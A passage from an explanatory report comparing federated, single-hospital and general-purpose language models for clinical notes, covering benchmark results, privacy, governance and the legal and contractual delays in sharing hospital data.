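Li and colleagues compared the federated models with the same Llama model without training, with Llama models each trained on a single source, and with one trained on all the notes pooled. They also tested GPT-4o, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, and Bio_ClinicalBERT, a much smaller and older clinical model. The federated models trained for only two rounds.

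A second version, Fed-MedLoRA+, adjusts each site's weight. The server tests each site's adapter on a few labelled notes of its own (five in these tests). It multiplies the site's share of the data by e^(−loss), where a higher loss means the adapter did worse, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If site X supplied 60% of the data and has a loss of 1.2, while site Y supplied 40% and has a loss of 0.5, X gets 0.6 × e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.18 and Y gets 0.4 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.24. After rescaling, X's weight is 43% and Y's is 57%.

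The server scores every site on the same five notes so that sites with careless labels or unrepresentative patients have less influence. But a hospital with perfect labels may still score badly because it has different patients or its doctors write differently, and those differences are a main reason for training across hospitals.

### What the federated models scored

The table gives F1 scores for the Llama models under strict matching, which counts an answer only if the model marks exactly the same words as the annotators and gives them the same label.

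| Sites | Task | Test notes | Untrained | Single site, average | Fed-MedLoRA | Fed-MedLoRA+ | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Entities | MIMIC-III | 0.345 | 0.803 | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.856 |
| 2 | Entities | MTSamples | 0.437 | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.870 |
| 2 | Relations | MIMIC-III | 0.203 | 0.648 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| 2 | Relations | MTSamples | 0.056 | 0.721 | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
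| 3 | Entities | MIMIC-III | 0.345 | 0.775 | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.840 |
| 3 | Entities | MTSamples | 0.437 | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.867 |
| 3 | Entities | UT Physicians | 0.256 | 0.798 | 0.897 | 0.898 | 0.909 |
| 3 | Relations | MIMIC-III | 0.203 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.771 | 0.851 |
| 3 | Relations | MTSamples | 0.056 | 0.703 | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.788 |
| 3 | Relations | UT Physicians | 0.091 | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.924 |

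With two sites, federated training nearly matched pooled training. Fed-MedLoRA+ scored 0.850 for entities on MIMIC-III, against 0.856 for the pooled model. For relations it scored 0.860, against 0.648 for single-site training. Its adaptive weights added at most 0.010 to the score of plain Fed-MedLoRA, and with three sites they helped in only some tests.

Adding the third site made the federated model worse on MIMIC-III. Its score for relations fell from 0.860 to 0.771, while the pooled model's fell only from 0.867 to 0.851. Li and colleagues suggest that the new site's different mix of entities and noisier labels pulled the shared model away from what suited the other sites. The averaging itself is probably part of the cause, since the pooled model saw the same notes and lost much less. Margins of error in the three-site tests reach 0.07 either way, so small differences between methods mean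 little, but the drop is a reason not to expect every new hospital to improve the model.

The gap between 0.648 and 0.860 also needs careful interpretation, because each single-site score is an average over models trained on different sources. For the two-site test on MIMIC-III, one of the two models was trained on MIMIC-III and the other only on MTSamples, so the average includes a model trained without any intensive care notes. A hospital deciding whether to join needs to know how the shared model compares with one trained on its own notes, and this kind of average doesn't show that.

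The outside tests are fairer because none of the models had trained on those notes. On these tests, the two-site Fed-MedLoRA+ model beat the average single-site model by 3 to 6 points of F1 (on a scale of 100) for entities and 6 to 7 points for relations, and it stayed within about 1 point of the pooled model. The gains over single-site training are worthwhile, though much smaller than the 21 points in the headline comparison.

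Li and colleagues applied the finished models to the four Yale patients' records, which contain 291 sentences and 488 labelled entities, to imitate a hospital with almost no labelled data. The three-site Fed-MedLoRA+ model scored 0.730, against 0.397 for the untrained model and 0.733 for the pooled one. They report no score on these records for a model trained on a single source, so the test shows that fine-tuning carries over to a new hospital but doesn't show that federation helped. Four patients are also too few to represent a health system.

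Strict matching makes some of the errors look worse than they are. Of 200 errors the team examined, 90 involved the wrong boundaries. In one, the annotators marked "His urine" and "serum tox screens" as two tests, and the model marked the whole phrase as one. The next most common error was missing an entity entirely, with 72 cases. Those errors would be far more serious for a hospital looking for drug reactions.

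A simulation with up to ten sites gives limited support for larger networks. With a smaller model of 1 billion parameters, federated training was nearly as good as pooled training with up to five sites. With ten, it was 3.9 points behind for entities and 7.5 for relations. The researchers created the sites by dividing the same notes at random, so all ten had the same mix of patients and writing styles. Real hospitals would differ from one another, which would make averaging harder.

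### What a hospital gains by joining

Cao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Fed-MedLoRA, made the comparison the earlier study lacked. They trained a separate adapter for each of the same three sources and tested it on notes from that source. They then averaged the adapters and tested the result on the same notes.

The benefit of averaging depended on how much each site had trained. After 30 steps of eight examples each, the averaged adapter scored 3.6 F1 points higher than the sites' own adapters with one language model and 4.1 points higher with another. After 120 steps, it scored 0.2 points higher with the first and 0.7 points lower with the second. The benefit also varied by site. At 60 steps with the Llama model, averaging raised the score on MIMIC-III by 11.0 points but lowered it on UT Physicians by 1.5.

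Hospitals with little labelled data or computing time therefore have the most to gain from federation, but training first on public data may be an easier option. Cao and colleagues first trained their adapters on public biomedical texts that other researchers had already labelled, mostly journal abstracts. At 30 steps, this raised the scores of the sites' own adapters by 13 to 14 points, more than three times the gain from averaging. At 480 steps per site, it raised the averaged adapter's score by only about 1 point.

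More frequent exchange did not help: with training fixed at 120 steps in total, two rounds of 60 did slightly worse than one round of 120. If that holds for real hospitals, they would need far fewer than twenty rounds and very little network traffic.

Both studies cover only fine-tuning on labelled notes for extraction. Neither tests summaries, answers to clinical questions or predictions about patients. Multi-hospital training holds more promise for pretraining, when a model could learn from millions of unlabelled notes. An adapter may be too small to absorb that much, and hospitals would then have to exchange whole models again.

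### Records and labels that do not match

In a federated project, hospitals must agree on data formats before training starts, or the same script will fail at one site and misread the data at another. An analyst working with pooled records can see that one hospital calls a column "DOB" and another "DateOfBirth", but in a federated project nobody sees both tables.

One solution is for every hospital to convert its records to the same structure and codes. In South Korea, 37 hospitals had done this with the OMOP Common Data Model, an international standard for health records, according to *Privacy-Preserving Federated Model Predicting Bipolar Transition in Patients With Depression*. A single script could then extract the training data at every participating hospital, and a new hospital could join without changes to the code. Connecting the hospitals' networks was still one of the hardest parts.

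Language models can do some of the work of converting a hospital's wording into standard terms. Kokash and colleagues tested a two-step method on descriptions of pregnancy outcomes. A search program first finds standard terms that seem close in meaning to the hospital's wording, and a language model then accepts or rejects each one. The search alone was not reliable enough. With the second step, overall performance ranged from 78% to 91%, depending on how the program searched for terms. Even at 91%, some terms are wrong or missing, and these errors are harder to notice when nobody can look at all the records together.

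Another option is to turn coded records into plain text, so that hospitals need not match their columns. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) compares this with matching columns by hand, though without federated training. When researchers moved a model to a new hospital and fine-tuned it on a tenth of that hospital's training data, the text method did about as well on average as matching by hand, so its benefit is saved labour rather than better predictions.

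Clinical notes are already text, but the labels for fine-tuning still have to match across hospitals. The datasets in the Yale studies all followed one labelling scheme, and annotators had relabelled the i2b2 notes to fit it. Hospitals would first have to agree whether "chest pain on exertion" is one problem or a problem with a condition attached, and then pay people to label notes that way. Many federated studies start after this work is done. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* explicitly assumes that the sites have already matched their variables and settled their agreements.

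Some hospitals will have labels for one task and not another. When Li and colleagues removed the relation labels from MTSamples in their two-site test, the scores for relations fell by 3 to 6 points. When they removed the relation labels from UT Physicians in the three-site test, the Fed-MedLoRA+ score for relations on that practice's notes dropped from 0.913 to 0.772, slightly below the single-site average of 0.778.

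### Unequal computers and staff

Every hospital in a federated project needs a computer that can train the model and someone who can fix it when it fails. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, write that sites may have anything from a single graphics processor to a large cluster, and they fear that rich institutions will dominate. If the coordinator waits for every site before averaging, each round takes as long as the slowest site needs, but if it doesn't wait, the slow sites have less influence on the model.

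A smaller model lets more hospitals take part. Training the 1-billion-parameter version of Fed-MedLoRA+ took about 2 GB of graphics memory instead of 14, but F1 fell by roughly 3 points for entities and up to 7 for relations. That loss may be acceptable if it allows a rural hospital to join, but it would also affect the large hospitals, since averaging requires everyone to use the same model.

Staff are a bigger expense than equipment. Peltonen and Chomutare estimate that most of a project's budget has to go to coordination, governance and helping specialists understand one another. To find a fault, a federated project needs someone at each affected site who is allowed to look at the data, whereas one engineer can find a fault in a central database. Changes to firewalls alone took weeks. Peltonen and Chomutare propose that hospitals take part at different levels, with some supplying only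 data or expertise and relying on better-equipped partners for the rest. This would help small hospitals join but make them dependent on the large ones.

### Agreements about updates, code and ownership

Hospitals still have to decide who may see the model updates even when records stay in place, because the updates can leak information about patients. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a way to decide how much scrutiny a project needs, drawing on experience with a federated network of the US National Cancer Institute. The framework is untested, and two of its contributors work for NVIDIA, whose free FLARE software it uses as its example.

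Reviewers rate the data and the model separately as high or low risk. Identifiable records are high risk, and so are language models, because of their size. A group of hospitals training a simple prediction model on de-identified records for research would need only a quick review, while one training a language model on patient records to support clinical decisions would need the fullest review. Before training, reviewers would check whether the model suits its purpose, works at every site, treats groups of patients fairly, memorises records and withstands attacks. They would repeat such checks on the finished model.

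The most demanding projects would also have to add noise to their updates, encrypt them, or both. Homomorphic encryption lets a server average the updates without being able to read them. In NVIDIA's tests it made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times larger. At that rate an 84 MB adapter would grow to about 1.3 GB, which a hospital could still send easily, but a 16 GB model would grow to 240 GB. Encryption hides updates only from the server, so the finished model could still memorise what a patient's note contained.

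Hospitals may argue more over program code than over data. The hospital that leads a project will want to send out new versions of the training code as it finds mistakes. A security officer at another hospital will see this as letting outsiders run their own software next to patient records. If the other hospitals refuse, the leader has to wait for their staff to install every change. If they agree, anyone who breaks into one of them could copy the code or alter it to extract data. Bottomly and colleagues expect disputes over this and recommend giving each person only the permissions the job requires.

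They also want hospitals to vet the people who fill the most powerful roles. A careless or dishonest project leader could use a model that memorises its training data and later recover records that never left their hospital. Vetting is also a legal question because the US Justice Department's limits on sending health data to certain countries apply to some individuals as well as to institutions.

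It is still unsettled who owns a model trained across several hospitals. Peltonen and Chomutare consider one trained at six institutions in five countries, and find that existing proposals either ignore ownership or give answers that a university's lawyers would not accept. In Europe the hospitals would probably share legal responsibility as joint controllers, which Peltonen and Chomutare call a fragile arrangement because it is untested. A contract would have to say who may sell the model, who pays if it harms a patient, and what happens when a hospital leaves, since removing its patients' data from the trained model is difficult.

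### Federated training on live hospital systems

Few federated projects reach real hospitals. Peltonen and Chomutare cite a count in which 5.2% of 612 healthcare studies involved real clinical applications. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review from January 2026, puts the share with real-world clinical deployment at 13%. The figures may differ because they come from different selections of studies. Projects that use clinical notes are rarer still, since most federated work in health relies on images or structured data, as Nascimento, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025) observed in *Federated Large Language Models in Healthcare*.

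Cooperation between institutions can work when the partners settle the details first. Kokash and colleagues describe a Dutch trial that processed patient data across two hospitals and a supercomputer centre. The partners had already agreed on the research goals, the contents of the data and the rules. But a workflow built around such an agreement is hard to reuse, even for a project with the same structure.

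The Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network tried to train language models on distributed hospital records. From 2022 to 2025, nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia worked on models in several languages to find medical implants and adverse drug reactions in clinical notes, using NVIDIA's software. Before building anything, the partners held workshops, where they found that even "data quality" meant different things to doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. They then spent months on a code of conduct, because their institutions wanted written rules on risk and liability.

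Peltonen and Chomutare, who took part, call the network a success because it got nine institutions to work together, but they acknowledge that legal and organisational obstacles limited its progress even though the software was ready. They still prefer federation to a central database, which they think would often worsen problems of trust and governance. They cite EHDEN, a European network that has converted more than 210 data sources in 30 countries to a common format, as proof that hospitals can cooperate on a large scale if someone pays for training and shared standards. However, EHDEN's achievement is preparing records for shared analysis, and Peltonen and Chomutare give no accuracy figures for the language models their own network set out to train.

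## The case for single-hospital and general-purpose models

Pooling and federated learning both require hospitals to reach agreements with one another, which took the Nordic-Baltic network months. A large health system can avoid this by training a model on its own notes, which never leave its computers. A hospital can also avoid it by using a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude, which was trained mostly on public text, and giving it a patient's record only when someone has a question about that patient.

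### From NYUTron to Lang1

The main example of a health system training alone is NYU Langone Health in New York. In 2023 its researchers introduced NYUTron, a language model trained on 7.2 million notes (4.1 billion words) on 387,144 patients. NYU Langone reported a drop in performance between its Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals, which Eric Oermann, the project's senior researcher, attributed to differences between their patients. Fine-tuning on local notes partly reversed the drop.

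NYU owns several hospitals and can combine their notes without asking anyone outside. Its results are therefore good evidence for training within one large organisation, but weaker evidence for training at a standalone hospital.

NYUTron's successor, Lang1, came out in November 2025. Jiang and colleagues collected 80 billion tokens of notes on 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023, and 627 billion tokens of web text. They sampled equally from the two, so notes made up half of the training tokens but only about a ninth of the collection.

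The researchers then tested Lang1 on five predictions that matter to running a hospital. They didn't have to label notes by hand because NYU's administrative records already contained the outcomes, such as whether an insurer had rejected the claim. All the test notes dated from 2024, later than the training notes, because a model in use has to predict future outcomes. Lang1's readmission score fell as the gap between the training and test periods grew, so a hospital that trains its own model will have to keep retraining it.

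The table gives AUROC for the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 and for Llama 3.2, a general model of the same size. Each model was fine-tuned separately for each task.

| Prediction | Type of note | Lang1 before fine-tuning | Lang1 after | Llama 3.2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | Discharge | 48% | 77% | 72% |
| Death during the stay | Admission | 56% | 96% | 95% |
| Length of stay, in four ranges | Admission | 55% | 77% | 73% |
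| Burden of chronic disease, in five ranges | Admission | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| Insurer's denial of the claim | Admission | 43% | 87% | 85% |

Lang1's scores on predicting these outcomes stayed near chance throughout pretraining on billions of words of notes, though its reading comprehension improved. Pretraining did make the later fine-tuning more effective. A copy that started from random weights and was fine-tuned on the same labelled notes scored 7 points lower on readmission.

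Jiang and colleagues also tested general models zero-shot, meaning without any training examples for the task. The best zero-shot score for predicting death was 94.2%, only 1.66 points below fine-tuned Lang1's. On the other four tasks, zero-shot scores ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. Fine-tuned Lang1 beat the best zero-shot model by 23.66 points on insurance denial.

Comparing Lang1 with general models that were also fine-tuned is more useful, because it isolates what NYU gained from pretraining on its own notes. Jiang and colleagues report that Lang1 leads these models by 3.64 to 6.75 points. That range is hard to reconcile with their task-by-task scores, in which Lang1 leads the small Llama by 5 points on predicting readmission but by only 1 on predicting death. By either set of figures, pretraining on 180 million notes produced a real but modest gain.

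The zero-shot test also put some general models at a disadvantage. The team could not see the probabilities behind GPT-4o's answers, so for most tasks they asked it each question ten times and counted the replies. This method allows only eleven different risk estimates for a yes-or-no question, and the resulting ties can lower AUROC. Every question also concerned a single note, so the test did not measure how any model would perform with a patient's whole record.

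### Taking the New York model to Boston

If a model trained in one health system works well in others, most hospitals don't need to train their own. In predicting readmission for the Boston patients in MIMIC-III, Lang1 scored only 1.3 points lower after fine-tuning on NYU notes than on Boston notes. The gap was similar for predicting deaths (83.7% against 85.5%), and the NYU version did slightly better on length of stay. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

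The general Llama model did better with NYU's labels than with Boston's on all three tasks, by 2.5 points on readmission and about 6 on each of the others. NYU had 8.6 times as many labelled notes for readmission, and when the team cut that set to Boston's size, the readmission advantage disappeared.

A hospital with few labelled outcomes may therefore do better with a large hospital's labels than with its own. This supports sharing between hospitals, at least of finished models. Lang1 would be awkward to share, however, because NYU's notes went into the training set "as-is", apparently without de-identification, and HIPAA does not settle whether a model's weights count as patient information.

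### Who could repeat Lang1

Training the 1-billion-parameter model took about 30 days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, which Jiang and colleagues estimate cost about $180,000. They argue that a large health system can afford this as easily as a routine computer upgrade, and that training its own model lets it keep its data in-house, spend less in the long run and adapt the model as its patients and paperwork change. NYU Langone's revenue was about $14 billion in 2024, according to Fortune, so the training cost was about 0.001% of its annual revenue.

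The $180,000 covers one training run but no staff. Nineteen researchers wrote the paper, and they thank a separate team that runs NYU's computing cluster. NYU also has an applied AI group that deploys and evaluates models across the health system, according to the group's head in the Coalition for Health AI's *Member Spotlight* (2026).

The records are even harder to get. NYU fine-tuned Lang1 to predict readmission using 362,259 labelled discharge notes. A hospital that discharges 5,000 patients a year would need about 72 years to collect that many, and by then the earliest notes would describe outdated care.

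### General-purpose models since Lang1

GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, the strongest general models in Lang1's comparison, are now far behind current models. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models questioned and examined simulated patients. GPT-4o met every requirement in 3.9% of cases, compared with 29.4% for Claude Opus 5. Lang1's lead over the older models is therefore a poor guide to how it would compare with current ones.

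Oermann was later a senior author of a study in which general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical chatbots on several tests, according to NYU Langone Health (2026). Companies that sell such chatbots have criticised the study's methods.

Tests on real clinical text matter more than exam questions. Leading models score about 92 on medical exams, but Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes a benchmark from Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, on which the top score was 44.8%.

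### Reading the record in the prompt

A general-purpose model can use records it never trained on. The hospital's software adds the relevant notes to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model's weights. NYU Langone drafts summaries of hospital stays this way. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, its doctors spent weeks defining a good summary before they wrote the instructions, and each fact in the draft links to its source note.

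Long records are the main difficulty, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Llama 3.1 answered 96.4% of questions correctly for the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% for the longest. The accuracy of Llama-Poro-2, a Finnish-adapted model, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded its token limit.

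*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to handle long records. The study used 63,878 de-identified notes from 68 Stanford patients, who typically had about 400 notes each. A language model drafted questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, such as what the latest bone marrow biopsy found. Physicians checked the questions and answers, and 508 passed.

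The simplest method gives the model as many recent notes as fit in its input. Dense retrieval divides the record into passages, converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives the model only the passages that most closely match the question. In a third method, the model runs its own searches until it rates the results as sufficient.

Cahoon and colleagues measured recall, the share of facts in the checked answer that the model also gave. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.78 when it read recent notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73 and GPT-5.4 0.72. Dense retrieval generally did as well as recent notes while using 69% fewer tokens, and letting the model search for itself brought no further gain.

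In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers. But the models left out a great deal, especially when an answer combined facts from several visits. Asked about one patient's pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two episodes linked to alcohol but omitted two later admissions in which a key enzyme was normal, which could mislead a doctor about the cause of the new pain. To catch an omission, a doctor has to do the reading that the model was meant to save, whereas an invented fact can be caught by looking for it in the record.

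The recall scores are probably a little too low, because a clinical question can have several good answers. Physicians approved alternative answers for 87 of the questions. Scoring each response against the most favourable answer raised recall by 0.12 on average.

Models do much better with shorter material. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test made up of questions about patients' discharge summaries, GPT-5.4 answered 98.28% correctly. Results on the same test cast doubt on the value of extra medical training. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, scored 62.08%, while the general version scored 66.69%.

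### Carrying out a doctor's tasks

Doctors also act on the information they find. For *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. They loaded slightly altered Stanford records into a working records system and had each model find the relevant data, choose a treatment, place the orders and write the note.

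GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of tasks. Developers have released stronger models since the study appeared in May, so current models would probably score higher.

The scoring was strict. A model had to pass every check in a task, and tasks averaged 6.7 checks. A model that passed each check 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 seldom reached a wrong conclusion. More often it left out a detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan, or described an order in its note without placing it.

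Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 looked up more of the record than Claude Opus 4.6 and covered the required items more consistently, but concluded that it had no more clinical knowledge. If thoroughness is what limits performance, general improvements in how models carry out tasks will help more than training on hospital notes. The study can't confirm this because it did not include a model trained on Stanford's notes.

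### Predictions that need local outcomes

Lang1's tasks are different because nobody can look up the answer in the record. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested small models on similar predictions with MIMIC-IV records. Qwen3.5 is a general model with 9 billion parameters. MedJev is a version of it trained further on data that included the Boston hospital's notes but not the outcomes it had to predict. The last column of the table gives results for the better of two simpler models that learned from up to 1,000 patients with known outcomes.

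| Prediction (AUROC) | Qwen3.5 | MedJev | Trained on local outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 89.9% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 66.4% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
| Return within 30 days | 65.0% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| Admission, predicted on arrival at the emergency department | 75.6% | 74.5% | 80.9% |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 76.9% | 74.2% | 82.4% |

The general model predicted deaths about as well as the locally trained ones, as general models did in Lang1's tests, but it was worse at predicting length of stay and emergency admissions. Medical textbooks describe the signs that a patient is dying, but whether a patient stays for eight days also depends on things they don't cover, such as free beds and how quickly the hospital can arrange care at home. The locally trained models would probably improve with data from more than 1,000 patients.

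Insurance denial is the extreme case. Lang1 scored 87% after fine-tuning on labelled denials, but only 57% to 61% after fine-tuning on any of the other four tasks. Training on more notes from other hospitals would probably not help much, because denials depend on the insurers' rules.

A hospital also needs local outcome data to turn a model's good ranking of patients into usable risk estimates. MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Lee and colleagues corrected this by fitting two numbers that rescale all the predictions without changing their order. With 50 labelled patients, the typical gap between predicted and actual risk fell from 29 percentage points to about 3. At that death rate, 50 patients include only one or two deaths, so a careful hospital would want several hundred labelled patients.

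Showing a model examples in the prompt does not seem to replace training on outcomes. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) found that adding other patients' notes to prompts about the 90-day survival of people with cancer reduced how often models predicted death without improving their predictions. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that frontier models gave realistic zero-shot estimates but generally trailed models built for the task. It recommends them mainly where nobody can build such a model.

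### Privacy when a record enters a prompt

Using records in prompts avoids much of what Foresight's critics objected to. A model that summarises a patient's notes for the doctor treating her uses them for the purpose for which she shared them. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't reveal her details to the next user.

If an outside company runs the model, however, the hospital discloses identifiable records with every prompt. Removing names and dates first would make many answers useless to the patient's doctor. In the United States, the company would normally be a business associate, and its contract should state whether it may store the prompts, let staff read them or use them for training. Stored prompts from hundreds of hospitals would form a new pool of patient records. If the company also trained on them, the hospitals would have pooled their notes without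 the governance that Cosmos has.

A hospital can avoid this disclosure by running an open model itself. Lee and colleagues ran MedJev on a laptop with 48 GB of memory, where it took about two seconds per record. The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On the Stanford questions, an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had a recall of about 0.74, close to the best score of 0.78. The best open model completed fewer than half as many of the doctors' tasks as GPT-5.5.

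It is also hard to verify that a general model contains no patient records, because developers often don't disclose their training data. Jiang and colleagues could only describe Llama's training data as an "unnamed public mix".

### What small and rural hospitals can use

General-purpose models offer small hospitals far more than in-house training does. The hospital with 5,000 discharges a year will never have NYU's records, but it would collect 1,000 known readmission outcomes in less than three months. That is about as many as the simpler models needed to match MedJev on readmission. It is also more than enough to correct a general model's risk estimates.

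The cost per question is also manageable. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that retrieval would cut the cost of running their whole benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 by $837, or 86%, which would lower the cost per question from about $1.90 to 27 cents.

Checking the answers is harder for a small hospital. Nineteen clinicians helped validate the Stanford questions, and eleven physicians reviewed the doctors' tasks. A rural hospital may not have that many doctors, so it would have to rely on tests done elsewhere. Most of the detailed tests so far used records from large academic centres in Stanford, Boston and New York, whose patients and notes may differ a great deal from those of a rural hospital.

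Small hospitals also depend on other institutions for their patients' histories. A rural hospital often sends its sickest patients to a larger one, which then holds the notes on their surgery or cancer treatment. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model doesn't need to train on other hospitals' records, but it still can't include a patient's earlier notes in the prompt if they are in another hospital's silo.

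## Does the law or the institution keep the records apart?

Hospitals' notes may stay in separate silos because privacy law forbids hospitals to share them for training. Or the law may permit a good deal of sharing, but hospitals decline requests or take so long that researchers give up. The first problem would require a change in the law, while the second would require hospitals to change how they handle requests, for example by reviewing contracts faster.

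### Where the law is the obstacle

Swedish law comes close to prohibiting federated learning in some cases, even though the method leaves records at each hospital. According to the legal analysis in *Balancing clinical relevance, legal boundaries, and technological solutions*, regional care providers may use it for quality assurance only if the dataset contains no personal data. Lawyers have to assess each project separately, and it is unclear whether a dataset without personal data would still be clinically useful.

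Several of the Canadian hospital staff and companies interviewed for *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems* also called the law on personal information a major obstacle, because a patient's consent to treatment in a public hospital typically doesn't cover reuse of the record.

The law is a much weaker explanation in the United States, where HIPAA allows records to be shared for research in several ways. Jwa, Norgaard and Poldrack (2025) point out in *Can I have your data?* that federal law does not require a contract for sharing de-identified data, though an institution may insist on one.

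An unclear law can lead institutions to withhold data that it allows them to share. A Thai policy maker quoted in *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools* recalled that when the country's data protection act took effect, "people stopped sharing data altogether", and attributed this to misunderstanding. Such cases are hard to assign to either the law or the institution, because the institution made the decision but a clearer law might have changed it.

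### From request to transfer

Suppose a researcher at a US hospital wants 200,000 de-identified discharge notes from a hospital across town to train a model, and a colleague there likes the idea. If the hospitals already have a suitable agreement, they can save months. Otherwise the request goes to several offices whose staff did not help plan the project.

Lawyers decide which HIPAA route applies, an ethics board approves the study or confirms that it doesn't need approval, and a security office asks where the notes will be stored and who can open them. University of Virginia (2025) says that all of these reviews take extra time, and lists the number of contracts each negotiator handles as a cause of delay. Jwa and colleagues add that legal offices tend to avoid risk and often lack the expertise to judge whether de-identification is adequate. This is harder to judge for notes than for tables,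 because a lawyer can check whether a table has a column of names but cannot read 200,000 discharge summaries.

The two sides then negotiate liability. An indemnity clause states who pays if the data leak or someone misuses them. Under a contract template that many US research institutions use, the recipient assumes all liability arising from its use, storage or disclosure of the data, which the provider supplies "as is". The recipient's negotiators may refuse these terms. A Stanford researcher's blog post, *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021), quotes a study in *Science* which found that negotiators at 13 of 48 universities had walked away from a deal over indemnity. According to the study, universities spend too long on these clauses when the data are low-risk. That advice is harder to apply to clinical notes, because de-identification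 could realistically miss a name.

The same study found that disputes over publication rights were less common but serious when they arose. Harvard Medical School's *Agreement Terms Quick Guide* (2024) gives a data provider 30 days to review a paper for confidential information, and up to 30 more if someone needs to file a patent, but does not let the provider veto publication. The Stanford blogger had turned down data more than once because the owners wanted more control than the university permits. A hospital may want such control if the notes could reveal its mistakes.

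Ownership is another common source of conflict. Jwa and colleagues advise both sides to settle early who owns data derived from the originals and who may share the derived data. In their project, one pair of partners did not settle this until after the analysis, which complicated a plan to publish the results openly. A trained model is arguably derived from the notes, so the hospitals need to agree whether the recipient may sell it, adapt it or give it to a third hospital.

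Most agreements also say what happens to the data when they end. The recipient can delete the notes, but the model it trained on them will still exist. If the contract mentions only "data", the two hospitals' lawyers can disagree about whether the model must be deleted too. A cautious data provider will therefore want a clause that limits training to a named model and purpose, which takes more negotiation and makes the notes less useful.

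### How long agreements take and what they cost

The best-documented timings come from health data other than notes. Jwa and colleagues describe a project that asked seven sites in six countries for the brain scans of 782 people. *Combining Three Cohorts of World Trade Center Rescue/Recovery Workers* describes a US cancer study that needed agreements between the holders of three groups' records and 13 state cancer registries. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* describes how hospitals in Munich and Rome calculated joint results without showing each other their records. *The Road to Hell Winds On* (Taylor, Pagel and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of congenital heart disease in England, LAUNCHES and CHAMPION.

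| Project | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | First contact to delivery, at the four sites that delivered | 2 to 12 months |
| Munich and Rome | Proposal to first calculation on patient data | 14 months |
| LAUNCHES | Start of study to last of five national datasets | 2 years 6 months |
| World Trade Center | Start of funding to last legal agreement | 2 years 7½ months |
| CHAMPION | First application to permission to reuse the LAUNCHES data | 1 year 10 months |
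| CHAMPION | That permission to the last additional dataset | 1 year 6 months |

Two hospitals exchanging notes would have fewer parties to satisfy than most of these projects, but they would also have to find and remove the names in the notes.

The English studies are the best test of the two explanations because Taylor and colleagues counted the documents, submissions and charges involved. To set up LAUNCHES, they wrote 39 documents totalling 345 pages and made 133 submissions to 11 bodies. The data holders charged £55,650, not counting the researchers' own time. For CHAMPION, the team wanted to reuse data already stored on its university's computers, but had to start the whole process again with 44 documents.

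The law did not forbid either study, since the team eventually got its approvals. It did require some of the paperwork, including the application to the Confidentiality Advisory Group. Other delays were unrelated to privacy law. Three of nine data extracts arrived with fields or detail missing, and one correction took 17 months. When two datasets passed to new controllers, nobody had a procedure for amending the old agreements. One dataset arrived two years after its approval, with a month of the study left.

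The team must eventually destroy the linked data. Two organisations considered keeping them for other researchers, but the governance requirements put them off.

The brain scan project had similar trouble. One agreement between Copenhagen University Hospital and another European site took five months to negotiate, even though the hospital had hired an outside firm to help with its backlog of data protection work. One of the seven sites refused and another never answered. The reasons the team quotes include a lack of time, uncertainty about whether anyone still had the files, and unspecified "issues" that made the data "untouchable". Only the last could be a legal objection. The four sites that delivered data then had to handle 28 requests for corrections, 20 of them at one site.

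### What data holders name as the obstacle

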